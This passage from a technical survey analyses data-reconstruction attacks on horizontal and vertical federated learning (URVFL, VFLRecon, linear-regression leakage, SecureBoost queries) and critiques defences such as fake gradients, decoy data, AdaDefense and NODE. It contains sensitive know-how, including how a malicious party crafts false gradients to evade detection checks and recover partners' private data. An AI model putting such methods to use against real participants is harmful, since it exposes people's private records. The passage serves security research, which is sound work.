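Moving the cut so that the feature party runs fewer layers protects the label party but exposes the feature party. The embeddings stay closer to the raw features, so the label party can more easily reconstruct the data.

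Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *URVFL*, which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025, describe a manipulating label party that makes this easier still. It doesn't recover the features from gradients. It sends false gradients that train the other parties' bottom models to produce embeddings it can decode:

1. Before training, the attacker uses complete records of its own to train an encoder, which imitates the other parties' bottom models, and a decoder, which turns embeddings back into features.
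2. During training, it replaces the top model with a network that judges both the class of an embedding and whether it came from the encoder. The returned gradients push the victims' embeddings towards those the encoder would produce for the same class.
3. The attacker runs the embeddings it receives through its decoder.

The attacker can't see or query the other parties' models. In the main tests it held half the features, all the labels and an auxiliary set of complete records, which was a tenth the size of the training set and came from the same source without overlapping it. The table compares the attack's PSNR, in decibels, with that of two earlier attacks. SDAR follows the protocol, while FSHA sends false gradients but does not use the labels.

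| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDAR | 17.9 | 14.9 | 14.8 |
| FSHA | 22.8 | 19.8 | 15.9 |
| FSHA when the victims use the SplitGuard check | 10.4 | 13.3 | 12.6 |
| URVFL | 25.1 | 21.1 | 17.6 |
| URVFL with the encoder trained during the attack | 25.3 | 26.2 | 17.5 |

SplitGuard looks for gradients that barely change when someone randomises the labels. Gradient Scrutinizer tests whether gradients differ more between records with different labels than between records with the same label. URVFL passed both checks because its false gradients depend on the labels, as genuine gradients do. Both checks use labels, which a feature party normally doesn't have, so real victims may find even the cruder attacks harder to detect than these results suggest.

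The results on tabular data are much weaker. Yao and colleagues standardised every feature to a variance of 1, so always guessing the average would give a mean squared error of about 1. URVFL's error was 0.42 on the Taiwanese credit card data, so it recovered a good part of the information. On a dataset of network traffic from connected devices, its error was 1.38, and no other attack did better than guessing the average either.

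The attack also depends on good auxiliary data. When the attacker prepared for handwritten digits with only pictures of clothing, or for CIFAR-10 with only Tiny ImageNet photos, the reported errors correspond to about 12 to 16 decibels. Using the wrong type of encoder, fully connected instead of convolutional, raised the error on CIFAR-10 more than eightfold. With five victims instead of one, each holding fewer features, the error on the network data rose from 1.38 to 1.98.

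### VFLRecon and changes in a local model

Zhu, Chen and colleagues study an honest-but-curious party that tries to recover the other parties' labels or features by observing its own bottom model. For each training step, their attack, VFLRecon, uses the gradient at the attacker's embedding, the bottom model's weights and outputs before and after the update, and the attacker's own features. The gradient, weights and outputs depend indirectly on the other parties' data, because that data affects the loss.

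The attacker first needs to learn how changes in its own part of the network relate to the labels or features it is missing. It trains a copy of the whole split network on a small set of complete records, which include the labels and every party's features, and tracks how its own part changes. It then trains a second network to predict the missing labels or features from those changes, and applies this network during the real training. The attacker must also know the architecture of the whole model. Between 100 and 1,000 complete records were enough in most tests, and the paper suggests that an attacker could buy or synthesise them.

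With half the features, VFLRecon recovered between 85% and 92% of the labels on six datasets, three tabular and three image. A model trained on the same small set to predict the labels from the attacker's own features reached 55% to 72%. VFLRecon reconstructed the other party's features with a mean squared error between 0.01 and 0.07, compared with 0.12 to 0.25 when they were predicted in a similar way. The comparison for images is not very demanding, because the predictions had errors of 0.22 to 0.25, and a uniform mid-grey picture can never have an error above 0.25 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

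Encryption made almost no difference to the attack, because it hid the embeddings from the label party but still let each party see its own model and updates. Batch size also mattered little between 1 and 128, probably because the attacker's inputs include a gradient for each record. The attacker's share of the features mattered more. With a quarter of the features, the attacker still recovered 81% of the labels on the motor data, but with 15% its accuracy fell by more than half.

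The proposed defence, VFLDefender, changes the gradient at the network's output before the label party passes it back through the layers. The label party clips and normalises the gradient, then replaces each entry with a random number of the same sign. A gradient of (0.67, 0.24, −0.91) might become (0.1, 0.5, −0.3). The table shows the share of labels that VFLRecon recovered, with the loss in the model's own accuracy in brackets:

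| Defence | Motor signals | Criteo (advert clicks) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 91.2% | 87.2% |
| VFLDefender | 69.5% (1.0%) | 58.3% (1.3%) | 64.5% (0.5%) |
| Marvell, noise designed to hide labels | 78.4% (2.3%) | 82.4% (2.4%) | 77.3% (3.7%) |
| Differential privacy, ε = 10 | 55.3% (34.1%) | 53.1% (38.2%) | 63.1% (35.3%) |
| Prediction from the attacker's own features | 62.2% | 55.4% | 62.5% |

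VFLDefender brings the attack's results close to what the attacker could predict without attacking on two of the three datasets, with little harm to the model. The error in the recovered features also rises, from 0.01–0.07 to 0.14–0.19.

These tests kept the attack's original settings. An attacker who expected the defence could apply it while training the copy of the network, and so learn from gradients with the same kind of noise. Because VFLDefender keeps the signs, it gives no protection when the top model only adds up the embeddings. For example, the changed gradient for Chloe still has its one negative entry at refund fraud.

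## Comparing what an attacker can learn in the two settings

Most attacks on federated learning target either the horizontal or the vertical setting, and they differ in model, data and kind of attacker, so their scores don't show which setting leaks more. In *Privacy Threats Analysis to Secure Federated Learning*, Li, Bao and colleagues (2021) attacked linear regression in both settings. They counted how many of the victim's values an honest-but-curious participant must already know to compute the rest.

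### Products between records and products between features

Linear regression predicts a number, such as a house price, as a weighted sum of features. In the vertical version, suppose the bank attacks the card company. Let X be the company's table, with one row per customer and one column per feature, and w its weights. The company's part of the scores is z = Xw. Let d be the list of prediction errors, one per customer. The gradient for the company's weights is Xᵀd, so one training step with learning rate η changes the partial scores by

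Δz = −η · XXᵀ · d

The bank finds z by solving its own gradient for the individual records, much as in vertical logistic regression. This requires at least as many columns as records in the batch. The bank also holds the labels, so it knows d. Each entry of XXᵀ is the dot product of two records' feature values. Every step on the same batch gives the bank more equations for these entries, and after enough steps it has all of XXᵀ.

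In the horizontal version, suppose the northern bank attacks the southern bank. The server returns the average of their two updates, so the northern bank can subtract its own share to get the southern bank's gradient, Xᵀ(Xw − y). Here X is the southern bank's table and y its labels. Both banks know w. Subtracting the gradients of two rounds removes the labels:

Δg = XᵀX · Δw

After enough rounds, the attacker has XᵀX. Each entry of this matrix is the product of two features, summed over all records.

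Suppose the victim's records are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, 2). The vertical attacker gets six products between records, and the horizontal attacker gets three products between features (14, 9 and 9). If the vertical attacker already knows the first two records, the third, (a, b), must satisfy

a + 2b = 6 and 3a + b = 8

The only solution is (2, 2). The attacker can compute any number of other records in the same way, because each has its own products with the two known records.

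In the horizontal setting, an attacker who knows the first two records can subtract their contributions from the three sums, which leaves a² = 4, ab = 4 and b² = 4 for the third record (a, b). That record is therefore (2, 2) or (−2, −2). If the victim also had a fourth record unknown to the attacker, there would be four unknown values but still only three sums.

### The known-data ratio

Suppose the attacker wants to recover n features of the victim's records. In vertical learning, rotating all the hidden records together leaves every dot product between them unchanged, as in the rotation argument for logistic regression. Such a rotation has n(n − 1)/2 adjustable angles, one for each pair of features, so the attacker must know that many values to rule out the rotated versions. If the attacker also knows the victim's final weights, they serve as one more known record, and the attacker needs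 n − 1 fewer values.

In horizontal learning, the records and features swap roles. The attacker needs m(m − 1)/2 values if the victim has no more records than features. With more records, the n(n + 1)/2 different products are too few to determine the table, and the attacker must know all the remaining values. Li and colleagues divide the number of required values by the size of the victim's table, mn, and call the result the known-data ratio:

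| Setting | Values the attacker must know | Known-data ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical, victim's final weights known | (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 | (n − 1)(n − 2)/(2mn) |
| Vertical, weights unknown | n(n − 1)/2 | (n − 1)/(2m) |
| Horizontal, m ≤ n | m(m − 1)/2 | (m − 1)/(2n) |
| Horizontal, m > n | mn − n(n + 1)/2 | (2m − n − 1)/(2m) |

The vertical formulas assume that the victim has enough linearly independent records.

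If a victim has 76 records with 6 hidden features each, or 456 values in all, a vertical attacker with the final weights needs to know 5 · 4/2 = 10 of them, or about 2.2%. These values must also be in suitable positions. For example, the attacker could know four values of one record, three of another, two of a third and one of a fourth, and then compute the other 72 records completely. In horizontal learning, a table of the same size gives the attacker only 21 different products, so it needs to know 435 of the 456 values, or about 95%. As the number of records grows, the share of values the attacker needs approaches zero in vertical learning and 100% in horizontal learning.

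The ratio marks the point at which the number of possible solutions becomes finite, but more than one may remain. With two hidden features and known weights, the ratio is zero, yet the true table and its mirror image both fit all the products. The attacker needs more information to choose between them.

### Experiments on FATE and PySyft

Li and colleagues ran the vertical attacks on FATE and the horizontal ones on PySyft, another open-source framework. They gave the attacker the required share of the victim's values and used a solver to compute the rest. The table shows some of the vertical results for linear regression and all the horizontal ones. "Fake" columns are random numbers that the attacker adds to its own data.

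| Setting | Dataset | Attacker's columns | Victim's features | Victim's records | Known-data ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | Motor temperature | 9 | 2 | 9 | 0% |
| Vertical | Residential building | 101 + 3 fake | 6 | 76 | 2.2% |
| Vertical | Red wine | 6 + 3 fake | 5 | 9 | 13.3% |
| Vertical | Residential building | 72 | 35 | 67 | 23.9% |
| Vertical | Residential building | 55 | 52 | 55 | 44.6% |
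| Horizontal | Red wine | 11 | 11 | 4 | 13.6% |
| Horizontal | House | 6 | 6 | 3 | 16.6% |
| Horizontal | Fish | 5 | 5 | 5 | 40% |
| Horizontal | Motor temperature | 11 | 11 | 11 | 45.4% |

The solver recovered the missing values with an average error of at most 0.31% in these vertical tests and a far lower average error in the horizontal ones. The slowest attack took 42 minutes. In vertical logistic regression, the ratios ranged from 0 to 38.6%.

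The ranges for the two settings overlap almost completely, despite the gap between 2.2% and 95% in the calculation above, because the victims in the horizontal experiments had only 3 to 11 records and never more records than features. No experiment covered the usual horizontal case of many records with few features, so the 95% comes from the formula alone.

The vertical tests were also small, with at most 76 records, although the motor dataset has almost a million. The attacker needs a column for every record in the batch, so FATE's default of one batch for the whole dataset would usually stop this attack too. A horizontal attacker can obtain the products between features from a batch of any size, but it learns less about each record from them as the batch grows.

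In tests with more than two parties, Li and colleagues let the attacker collude with the coordinator. In vertical learning, the coordinator can decrypt both the victim's gradient, Xᵀd, and the errors d. The equations are then linear in X, and the attacker recovered the victim's entire table in every test without knowing any values in advance. In horizontal learning, the coordinator can supply the victim's gradient but not its errors, which never leave the victim, so the attacker still gets only products between features. Much of the difference between the settings arises because vertical parties hold data on the same people and therefore all train on the same errors.

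### How fair the comparison is

The calculation with 76 records uses tables of equal size, but splitting one real dataset by rows or by columns gives the victim tables of different shapes. A horizontal victim with 76 records from the residential data would hold all 107 features, so its known-data ratio would be 75/214, or 35%, instead of 95%. The attacker would still need 2,850 values, compared with 10 in the vertical case. With 10,000 records, the horizontal ratio would rise to 99.5%.

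The vertical attacker can also query the finished model. It sends the victim made-up customers with feature values of its choice, reads the unencrypted partial scores and computes the victim's final weights. In the system that Zhao and colleagues describe, the label party can't choose these values because it sends only a record identifier, and the other parties look up their own data. But even without the queries, the attacker in the 76-record case needs only 15 values (3.3%) instead of 10, so the queries account for very little of the gap.

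The same paper's attack on SecureBoost, the encrypted system for decision trees, depends much more on such queries. The label party submits hundreds of made-up records that differ in one hidden feature and observes where the tree's output changes. Each round narrows the range that could contain the split by a factor of 400. In one model, the attacker located all 102 of the victim's splits to within 0.0000001 in 306 rounds, which took over five hours. The attacker can then use each training record's path through the trees to find the ranges that contain its hidden values. A system that accepts only identifiers would block these chosen inputs.

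Fake columns let the vertical attacker recover larger batches. In the logistic regression tests on breast cancer data, three fake columns raised the number of records recovered from 20 to 23. The attacker needed to know 36 values in both cases, so the share of values it needed to know fell from 18% to 15.7%. Li and colleagues found that fake columns hardly affected training, so the other party might not notice them. They call their attacker honest-but-curious, but inventing data goes beyond analysing what it receives. A horizontal attacker can't use this method because all the parties share the same columns.

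The choice of a linear model matters more. In linear regression, the horizontal gradient depends on the records only through XᵀX and Xᵀy, so no attack can extract anything else from it. The 95% figure doesn't apply to networks with ReLU, where the cascading attack can recover entire horizontal batches without knowing any values in advance. It doesn't apply to horizontal logistic regression either, because each client can compute the exact sigmoid on its own data, and changing the weights then reveals more than XᵀX and Xᵀy. Li and colleagues tested only linear regression in horizontal learning.

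Finally, the comparison assumes that the attacker is a participant in both settings. This leaves out the strongest common attacker in horizontal learning, a server that sees each client's update separately because secure aggregation is not used. A participant in a two-client system can subtract its own update to isolate the other client's, but with ten clients it is left with the sum of the other nine updates.

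For vertical learning, Li and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the attacker holds the labels, but the attacker may not need them. If training doesn't penalize large weights, a feature party with enough columns can solve its gradient for the errors at each step. The labels don't change between steps, and the party knows its own part of the scores, so any remaining change in the errors comes from the label party's part. From that change, the feature party can again recover the products between records.

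### Differences that affect the attacker

The known-data ratio captures only part of the difference between the settings. The table compares them on the conditions the main attacks rely on.

| Factor | Horizontal learning | Vertical learning |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of batch members | Usually only the client that draws the batch | All data holders, and often the server |
| Return of the same records | In every epoch at an organisation; a phone may take part only once | In every epoch |
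| Other data on the same people | The attacker normally has none | The attacker has other features, the labels or both |
| Number and permanence of parties | From two organisations to millions of phones | A few organisations, all needed for predictions too |
| Messages | The gradient of the whole model, summed over records | Embeddings and gradients for each record, or batch gradients for each party's own part |
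| Local steps before a message | Often many | Usually none |
| Summing over clients | Secure aggregation can mix different people's data | Adding parties' contributions doesn't mix people |

CAFE's advantage comes from the attacker knowing the batch indices. Jin and colleagues note that the attack would also work in horizontal learning if the attacker knew them. Hiding the indices from the server would remove this advantage in vertical learning.

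But the data holders have to know the indices, which also weakens differential privacy. If each step uses a secret random 1% of the records, an observer can't tell whether a particular person was included, so the same guarantee needs less noise. *PBM-VFL* (2025) notes that vertical learning doesn't directly get this benefit, because the parties and the server know which records each step uses. *Privacy-preserving Data Sharing on Vertically Partitioned Data* (2020) treats a party that knows the indices as if every record took part in every step, and calls the resulting bound highly pessimistic.

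Jin and colleagues at Visa Research restore the benefit for one type of vertical system. The parties freeze their local models and give several servers random shares of the embeddings. The servers then secretly shuffle the records before each epoch, so nobody knows whose records are in which batch.

Whether an attacker sees the same party in many rounds depends more on who the parties are than on how they split the data. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) gives a typical range of 2 to 100 clients for learning between organisations, where each may take part in every round. A phone will probably take part only once in a training task. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) gives the same range and says organisations are expected to stay throughout training. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) says that phones are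 usually assumed to have no lasting identifier, which makes it harder to link their updates across rounds.

*Scalable federated machine learning with FEDn* (2021) notes that organisations can split data by row or by column, while learning across phones is horizontal. A horizontal group of twenty hospitals therefore gives an attacker much the same repeated contact as a vertical group. However, Wu and colleagues list "one-shot" vertical methods in which each party sends its representations only once, so an attacker can't collect sums over many steps. They warn that these methods may be less accurate.

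However, only vertical learning routinely gives the attacker other data on the same people. A bank that recovers a purchase count knows which customer it belongs to, whereas a record recovered from a horizontal gradient may have no name attached. Membership inference tests whether a person's data was used in training. Wu and colleagues consider it less of a concern in vertical learning because the partners learn who is in the shared dataset when they match their records.

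A feature party may know less about the model than a horizontal client. It sees only its own part of the network, and Zhao and colleagues stress that the label party doesn't have to tell it what the model predicts or how many classes there are. An attacker might therefore sort customers into the right groups without learning what the groups mean. Zhao and colleagues also found that gradients separate the classes well only early in training, while embeddings become useful for this only later.

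A horizontal client sends the gradient of the entire model, which can be enough to recover a whole batch. Local training hinders gradient matching far more than it hinders the SPEAR attack. In vertical learning, the parties usually exchange values at every step, so these values are exact.

Secure aggregation is the clearest advantage of horizontal learning. *VAFL* (2026), which proposes training vertical models by solving equations directly rather than with gradients, explains why the settings differ. Each horizontal client can compute the products between features on its own data, which form the XᵀX tables from the attack by Li and colleagues. The clients' tables can then be added together, and secure aggregation can hide each one in the total. Vertical learning also needs products between one party's columns and another's, which neither party can compute alone.

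Jin and colleagues at Visa describe a similar obstacle for neural networks. No party in the vertical setting can compute its model update alone, so existing methods for adding up finished updates don't apply.

### How widely organisations use vertical learning

Wu and colleagues found few vertical systems in real use and concluded that the algorithms were not ready for widespread deployment. Liu and colleagues, however, wrote in 2022 of rapid growth in real-world applications, and the 2026 Visa paper refers to the "ubiquity" of vertical learning. But the examples in its introduction (fraud detection by banks and card companies, and advertising measurement) describe what companies may want to do and don't name any running systems.

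For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people with experience of federated learning between organisations. Eleven were listed as working at the production stage and ten on proofs of concept. The study found that adoption remained limited and that the most prominent production systems ran on devices belonging to users of large technology companies. Interviewees mentioned trust, contracts and privacy law as obstacles, but few saw communication overhead as a major one. The study doesn't count vertical and horizontal systems separately, so it supports Wu and colleagues only indirectly.

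Research on vertical learning also concentrates on unusually clean data. All 23 algorithms that Wu and colleagues compared can handle two parties whose records match completely, but such pairs were very rare in their database corpus. Only two could handle the most common case, in which the parties share columns but have no exact matches. About a quarter of the potential pairs had no columns in common, and Wu and colleagues knew of no algorithm for them. Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem with backdoor attacks, in which a party secretly trains the model to respond to a hidden signal. Attacks with near-perfect published results became practically useless on realistic vertical datasets.

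In about two thirds of the potential pairs in the corpus, however, one party had less than half as many columns as the other. Under Li and colleagues' formula, this is the riskiest situation for the party with fewer columns, because its partner has enough columns to separate the records in larger batches and fewer hidden features to recover. The 2.2% case, with 101 columns against 6, is an extreme example.

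## Uploading fake gradients

CAFE works only if the parties upload their true gradients, because each step of the attack solves equations built from those gradients. As a countermeasure, Jin and colleagues proposed in the same paper that each party upload a fake gradient, similar enough to the true one for the model to keep learning but different enough to make the server's equations wrong.

### The algorithm

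At every training step, a party does the following:

1. It draws a set of random gradients, whose entries are independent normal numbers with mean 0 and variance σ², and sorts each one from largest to smallest.
2. It computes the true gradient for the batch and sorts the entries by absolute value, keeping a record of their original positions.
3. It picks the random gradient closest to the sorted true one. If even that one is further away than a threshold τ, it draws a new set and tries again.
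4. It pairs each true entry g with the random number r of the same rank, combines the two, and puts the result in the true entry's original position.
5. It uploads the resulting list.

The pseudocode combines the two numbers with the formula

uploaded entry = min(r, max(g, −r))

Suppose the true gradient is (0.9, −0.5, 0.2, −0.1), whose entries are already in descending order of absolute value, and the closest random gradient is (0.8, 0.3, −0.2, −0.7).

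| True entry | Random number | Effect of the formula | Uploaded entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | Clips to between −0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | Clips to between −0.3 and 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | Replaces | −0.2 |
| −0.1 | −0.7 | Replaces | −0.7 |

A positive random number clips the true entry unless it is already small enough, while a negative one always replaces it. Here the smallest true entry has received a large value, although according to the paper, the pairing keeps large and small values in the same positions as in the true gradient.

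The cause seems to be that the pseudocode sorts the true entries by absolute value but the random ones by signed value. The main text describes both sorts only as "in descending order". If the party sorts both by signed value, the same formula gives (0.8, −0.7, 0.2, −0.2), which has a cosine of 0.98 with the true gradient, compared with 0.76 for the printed version.

The scale of the random numbers is another problem. Most entries of a real gradient are usually far below 1, but Jin and colleagues used a variance of 1.1. Nearly every positive random number would then exceed its true entry and leave it unchanged. The printed pseudocode would upload the larger half of the true entries almost intact and replace the smaller half with negative numbers averaging about −0.84. At the paper's learning rate of 0.1, each parameter whose entry was replaced would rise by about 0.08 per step, regardless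 of the data. A network could hardly learn this way, but theirs did, so the code used in the experiments may well differ from the pseudocode.

### The convergence argument

The case for why training still works comes from a method for saving communication. In Chen, Giannakis and colleagues (2018), in *LAG*, a client whose gradient has barely changed sends nothing, and the server reuses the old one. The server therefore updates the model with a slightly wrong gradient. Let G be the true gradient over all the data, e the error in the one the server uses, and S a constant that limits how fast the gradient can change as the model moves. With a step size of 1/S, the paper's bound becomes

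change in loss ≤ −(‖G‖² − ‖e‖²) / (2S)

The loss is guaranteed to fall as long as the error is shorter than the gradient. With a gradient of length 1 and an error of length 0.5, the loss falls by at least 0.375/S. Later in training, when the gradient has shrunk to 0.4, the loss may not fall with the same error. The permitted error must therefore shrink as training proceeds.

In LAG, a single client doesn't know the length of the total gradient, so it estimates this length from how far the model has moved in recent steps (ten in the paper's simulations). The limit therefore tightens as the model settles. An old gradient can still meet it, because the old gradient approaches the new one once the model stops moving. A client that can't meet the limit sends its true gradient.

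Fake gradients have neither property. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold has to decrease and say that they set a sufficient one, but their algorithm takes τ as a fixed input and they give no value for it. If a party's fake gradient misses the threshold, the party draws another instead of sending the true gradient. The random numbers also don't shrink with the true gradient, so as the true gradient goes to zero, its distance from a random gradient approaches the random gradient's length. For the 1,024 biases of the first fully connected layer in the paper's tests, that length is about √(1,024 · 1.1) ≈ 34.

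Picking the best of many random gradients hardly helps. Jin and colleagues drew 1,000, and the shortest of 1,000 would still have a length of about 31. The chance that any one draw is half the usual length is below 1 in 10¹⁴⁰, so with a threshold that tight, the party would practically never stop drawing. It could meet the threshold by reducing σ as the true gradient shrinks, but the algorithm doesn't do this. The search also takes a lot of computation, since 1,000 random gradients for a model with a million parameters require drawing and sorting a billion random numbers at every step.

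The theorem also doesn't fully cover its use here, because LAG assumes that each client computes its gradient on all its data, whereas CAFE's parties use batches. Chen, Sun and Yin (2020) found in *LASG* that LAG's rule works poorly with batches, because gradients from two different batches still differ after the model has stopped moving. Clients could almost never skip a message under a strict limit, and could do so only at first under a loose one. Tianyi Chen is an author of all three papers, and *LASG* appeared before *CAFE*. The fake-gradient algorithm avoids this difficulty by comparing the fake with the true gradient of the same batch. But a fake close to the batch gradient can still be far from the gradient over all the data, which is the one in the guarantee.

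*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) gives more general conditions under which training with an altered gradient converges. On average, the altered gradient must point at least partly in the true direction, and the length of its average may be at most a fixed multiple of the true gradient's length. Its variance may be at most a constant M plus a multiple of the true gradient's squared length. For a strongly convex loss, the final loss then exceeds the minimum by at most an amount proportional to M and to the learning rate. Fakes of a fixed size break the limit on the average's length near the optimum, so this theorem doesn't cover them either. They may still work in practice, since the conditions are sufficient for convergence but not necessary.

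### What the experiments measured

Jin and colleagues tested the protection on CIFAR-10 with a fixed model, the best case for CAFE. The recovered images had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 28.68 decibels with true gradients and 7.67 with fake ones. The typical pixel error rose from about 4% of the full range to 41%, which left the recovered images unrecognisable.

For the cost, they plotted the training loss on three datasets and concluded that fake gradients do "not lose the training efficacy". An appendix gives figures for one run, without naming the dataset:

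| Iterations | True gradients | Fake gradients | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 2.77–2.78 |
| 1,000 | 1.08 | 1.95 | 2.69 |
| 2,000 | 0.54 | 1.38 | 2.85 |
| 3,000 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 2.85 |
| 4,000 | 0.38 | 1.09 | 2.92 |
| 6,000 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 2.69 |
| 8,000 | 0.46 | 1.15 | 2.69 |

The model learns from fake gradients, but at every checkpoint after the start its loss is 1.8 to 2.9 times as high as with true gradients. At no checkpoint is the loss with fake gradients as low as true gradients made it after 2,000 iterations. If the loss is the usual cross-entropy, a value of 0.46 means that the model typically gives the correct class a probability of 63%, and 1.15 means 32%. It is unclear how much fake gradients would reduce the model's accuracy, because the paper reports no accuracy on unseen data for models trained this way.

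The learning rate also raises doubt about the benefit of fake gradients. CAFE's score during training fell as the learning rate rose, and the highest rate in those tests was 0.001. If the parties in the fake-gradient runs trained at 0.1, a hundred times that rate, the attack might have failed against their true gradients too. The paper shows that fake gradients stop the attack on a fixed model and that a model can learn from them while its weights are being updated. It doesn't show a case where a party needs fake gradients to stop the attack and the model still learns from them.

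### The comparison with differential privacy

The last column of the table covers four separate runs, with ε at 0.1, 1, 5 and 10. Their losses are identical to two decimal places at every checkpoint after the first row. Jin and colleagues conclude that differential privacy can't reduce the loss effectively and that fake gradients are the better choice.

The figures more likely result from a fault in the baseline. Under the usual rules, ε = 0.1 requires about a hundred times as much noise as ε = 10, so the four networks should not have followed the same loss curve. The ε setting may have had no effect, or all four networks may have collapsed to the same useless output. Their losses are also higher than that of a model that gives every class equal probability. Assuming cross-entropy again, that model's loss would be 2.30 with ten classes and 1.61 with five, and none of the paper's three main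 datasets has more than ten.

To test differential privacy, Jin and colleagues clipped the gradients to a length of 3 and added noise, but they don't report the amount of noise or an attack score. A useful comparison would reduce the noise until the model learned about as well as it does with fake gradients, then run CAFE against both defenses.

The paper concedes that fake gradients provide no differential privacy by themselves, since the method is "still deterministic in its essence". It generates random numbers but places them according to the true gradient, so changing a single record can rearrange the upload.

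### An attacker who knows about the fakes

The attack in these tests treated every upload as genuine. An attacker who had read the paper would know that some uploads may be fake and would do better. The size of the improvement depends on which version of the algorithm the parties run.

If the clients follow the printed pseudocode and the true gradient entries are small, the server can recognise most of the fake entries because they are large and negative. It can discard these and keep the rest, which are almost all exact. CAFE's first step solves a separate set of equations for each output of the layer, so the server can collect batches until it has enough genuine entries for that output. With roughly half the entries missing, it would need about twice as many batches, or more for outputs whose gradients are usually small.

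If the parties sort by signed value and send the random numbers themselves, the upload contains none of the true entries but preserves their order. In the example, the upload would be (0.8, −0.7, 0.3, −0.2). For a gradient with thousands of entries, the sorted random numbers are also nearly the same at every step, so the fake gradient amounts to a fixed distortion of the true values. A server could approximately reverse this distortion if it can estimate the typical distribution of true gradient entries, for instance by training the model on similar data.

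The attacker might not need to work out the distortion by hand. *Learning to Invert* (2022) uses gradients from an auxiliary dataset to train a network that turns gradients back into records. To adapt the network to a defence, the attacker applies the defence to those training gradients. No published work appears to test CAFE's fake gradients against this kind of attack, or to test them independently at all. Researchers have instead proposed other substitutes for the gradient.

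### Gradients of decoy data

A client can also invent data and upload the gradient computed on them, instead of inventing the gradient directly. *FedDef* (2022) does this for network intrusion detection, where clients train a model to recognise malicious traffic. Each client transforms its private records into pseudo data that look different but produce a similar gradient, and uploads that gradient. A successful inversion then yields only the pseudo data. The paper considers an attacker who would use stolen traffic records to train a generator of traffic that evades the detector, and reports that pseudo data are useless for this.

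Whether suitable decoys exist depends on the batch. Earlier, the records (2, 3) and (4, 1), with sensitivities of 0.5 and 1, gave a summed weight gradient of (5, 2.5) and a bias gradient of 1.5 at one output. The records (6, 1) and (2, 2) would be perfect decoys because they give the same sums if they have the same sensitivities. A single record has no perfect decoy, because its weight and bias gradients at that output determine it exactly. The client would have to accept a noticeably different gradient. For example, if it replaced (2, 3) with (4, 1), the cosine between the two gradients at that output could be at most 0.76.

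*Concealing Sensitive Samples against Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (2022) keeps the real records in the batch and adds decoys. It designs each decoy to look unlike a sensitive record but have a similar gradient, so that an attacker can't tell which of the two contributed to the sum. It then projects the combined gradient to keep it close to the original batch's gradient.

Both methods aim for an upload close to the true gradient, which limits what they can hide. If the two were identical, the server would receive the same information as it would without a defence. Any protection would then come from other data that fit the gradient equally well, and whether such data exist depends on the batch and the model. The decoys can mislead an attack only to the extent that the upload differs from the true gradient, and that difference also disturbs training.

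### Sending an optimiser's output

*Gradients Stand-in for Defending Deep Leakage in Federated Learning* (Hu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) proposes AdaDefense, which uses the Adam optimiser to make a substitute for the gradient. For every parameter, each client keeps a running average of the gradient, m, and of its square, v. The client corrects both averages for starting at zero, then uploads m/√v instead of the gradient, without sharing either average.

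In eleven tests with federated averaging, AdaDefense changed accuracy on test images by −3.6 to +3.2 percentage points, with an average drop of 0.3 points. GRNN, the main attack, recovered almost perfect images from single-image gradients without the defence. Against AdaDefense, it produced mostly unrecognisable images, and the examples shown had wrong labels.

The squared errors behind the paper's PSNR figures are probably miscalculated. With the defence, PSNR ranges from about 26 to 30 decibels, which would mean a typical pixel error of 3% to 5%, far too small for images described as completely distorted. Structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones, fits the description better. It fell from 1.000 to −0.003 for handwritten digits on a small network, but only from 0.917 to 0.434 for CIFAR-100 images on a ResNet-18, so some structure remained in those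 images.

Hu, Ren and colleagues claim that an attacker cannot infer private data from the substitute because the attacker lacks the running averages. But in the first round, these averages contain only the current gradient. After the correction, m equals g and v equals g², so the client uploads g/|g|, which is the sign of each entry. For example, the gradient (0.9, −0.5, 0.2, −0.1) becomes (1, −1, 1, −1).

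iDLG's label rule needs only signs, because the correct class is the one with the negative weight gradient. The server can therefore read the label from the first upload for a single image, even though GRNN got it wrong. Entries that are exactly zero also stay zero, so if the network begins with a fully connected layer and the image has a black background stored as zeros, the upload would show the outline of the digit. The second upload depends only on the ratio of each entry to its value in the first round. The method does hide the relative size of different entries, so the server can't recover the record by division.

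### Noise at right angles to the gradient

*CENSOR* draws its substitute from directions perpendicular to the true gradient. It compares this defence with four others and, unlike the CAFE paper, also tests attacks adapted to it. However, a small step perpendicular to the gradient leaves the loss unchanged, to a first approximation. Ren and Zhang note that such a step can never reduce a convex loss, which lies on or above its tangent everywhere. They also found an error in an earlier perpendicular defence that had left its gradients pointing partly in the true direction. They report that training could fail once they corrected the error.

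The paper's own method, NODE, keeps the true gradient and adds perpendicular noise in proportion to the gradient's length. For example, if the gradient is (3, 4), with length 5, and the noise is (−8, 6), with length 10, the client uploads (−5, 10). This looks quite different from the original gradient but still contains all of it as one component. The cosine between the uploaded and original gradients is 0.45, and it doesn't change as the gradient shrinks. The noise shrinks to zero with the gradient, so the constant M is zero and there is no lasting gap in the loss.

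Uploading fake gradients slows training. If the noise averages to zero, the theorem's limit on the learning rate is divided by one plus the squared ratio of the noise's length to the gradient's. For noise twice as long as the gradient, the limit falls to a fifth, and training at that limit may take about five times as many steps. Ren and Zhang report that the method balances accuracy and protection better than existing defences on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and chest X-rays.

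They also prove a lower bound on the attacker's error that grows with the distance between the uploaded and true gradients. The proof covers an attacker who looks for data whose gradient equals the upload. If a client doubled its gradient, the distance and the guaranteed error would both be large, but an attacker who knew of the doubling could recover the true gradient by dividing by two. NODE's random noise is much harder to remove, but the bound doesn't establish how much harder.

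## Other defences and their cost in accuracy

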